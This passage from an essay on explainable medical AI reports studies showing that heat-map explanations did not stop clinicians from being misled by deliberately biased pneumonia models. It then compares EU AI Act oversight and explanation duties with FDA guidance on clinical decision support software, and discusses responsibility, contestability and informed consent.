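Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. For the accurate model, they highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. For the model biased by age, they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

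Clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments without AI. The table shows their accuracy with each kind of model, calculated from that baseline.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| **Biased model** | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

Clinicians made three assessments per patient, and the biased predictions caused about one extra mistake for every three patients. The heat maps prevented only about one mistake for every 15 patients, an improvement that was not statistically significant. Most of the harm came from a fall in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

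This result is especially damaging to the fourth premise because the third roughly held. The model was responding to signs of age, and the heat maps showed them. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice the problem. Some clinicians may have dismissed the colours over the bones as noise, not understood what a heat map shows, or given the AI the benefit of the doubt. In another study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't".

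The experiment was only an online survey with no real patients, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. Radiologists might have recognised the significance of a map over the collarbones. Heat maps are only one format, and the AI of 2022 is a poor guide to current systems. But later trials with clinicians, including the one in which heat maps failed to reduce radiologists' over-reliance, give little reason to think the problem was limited to this study.

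A perfectly faithful explanation can also fail. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people saw either a model's complete formula or only its predictions. Although the formula described the model exactly, people who saw it were less likely to catch the model's obvious errors.

The fourth premise holds for some tasks, such as mazes, but not reliably for doctors reading medical images. A hospital could therefore require an explanation for every flag and still have overseers who miss most of the software's errors.

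The same heat maps might be more useful to engineers than to clinicians, who see one map at a time with a patient waiting. Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases. An engineer who looked at 500 maps and saw that the pneumonia model kept highlighting bones would have strong evidence that the model relied on a shortcut, and could withdraw it before any clinician used it.

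### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a consideration but doesn't require an explanation of every output, so it is closer to the first premise than to the second.

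*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. These include medical devices, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged head-scan program after 2028 without Article 14 applying to it.

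Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 regulation did not amend this article, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 should apply. Its force before December 2027 is less clear, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a patient would not have it merely because her doctor used an AI medical device. It belongs to the person affected by a decision, who usually learns of the decision too late to prevent an error.

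In the US, by contrast, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) sets out four criteria that a program must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One criterion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the program lets professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

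Much of the information the FDA recommends is institutional, although the recommendation sounds like the Explanation View. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the information includes the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. That change is sensible because a hurried doctor may not read the basis for the advice.

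The head-scan program can't use this exemption because, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, it doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The program is therefore a medical device even if it explains every flag perfectly. The FDA can also clear triage software that offers no explanation. In practice, US law comes close to the Explanation View for software exempt from device regulation and to the Validation View for regulated software.

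### Other reasons for explanations

Explanations could be worth having even if they never helped anyone catch an error. In a Danish survey that Gerdes cites, people's first priority for medical AI was that physicians remain responsible for treatment. Explainability came second, ahead of testing for discrimination. A doctor who is responsible for a decision has to be able to justify it afterwards, but her reasons should be her own, such as what she saw on the scan and how accurate she knew the software to be. A record of the software's advice and her response may help her justify the decision more than a heat map of what influenced the software.

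Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, whose work Gerdes discusses, argue that patients need four kinds of information to be able to challenge a decision, which is known as contestability: what health data the AI used, how biased it might be, how well it performs and what part it played in the decision. Most of this is about the system and the hospital, and a hospital could provide it without explaining the model's reasoning. Gerdes doubts that many patients could use the information, especially on top of the news about their own health.

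Informed consent depends on what matters to the patient as well as on the facts. Holm gives the example of Hannah, who may refuse a treatment because it would stop her doing something important to her quality of life. No prediction, however accurate, can settle that choice for her. An explanation may help her if it makes the risks and alternatives clearer, but a list of the model's most influential inputs probably won't.

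These purposes also require different kinds of explanation. To catch an error, a doctor needs an explanation she can check, and it may not matter whether it describes how the software works. To challenge a decision, a patient needs the true reason for it. Suppose the software missed a bleed because it handles scans from an older machine badly, but the hospital tells the patient that the bleed was too faint to see. She may accept this as bad luck, and the hospital may go on using the software with that machine.
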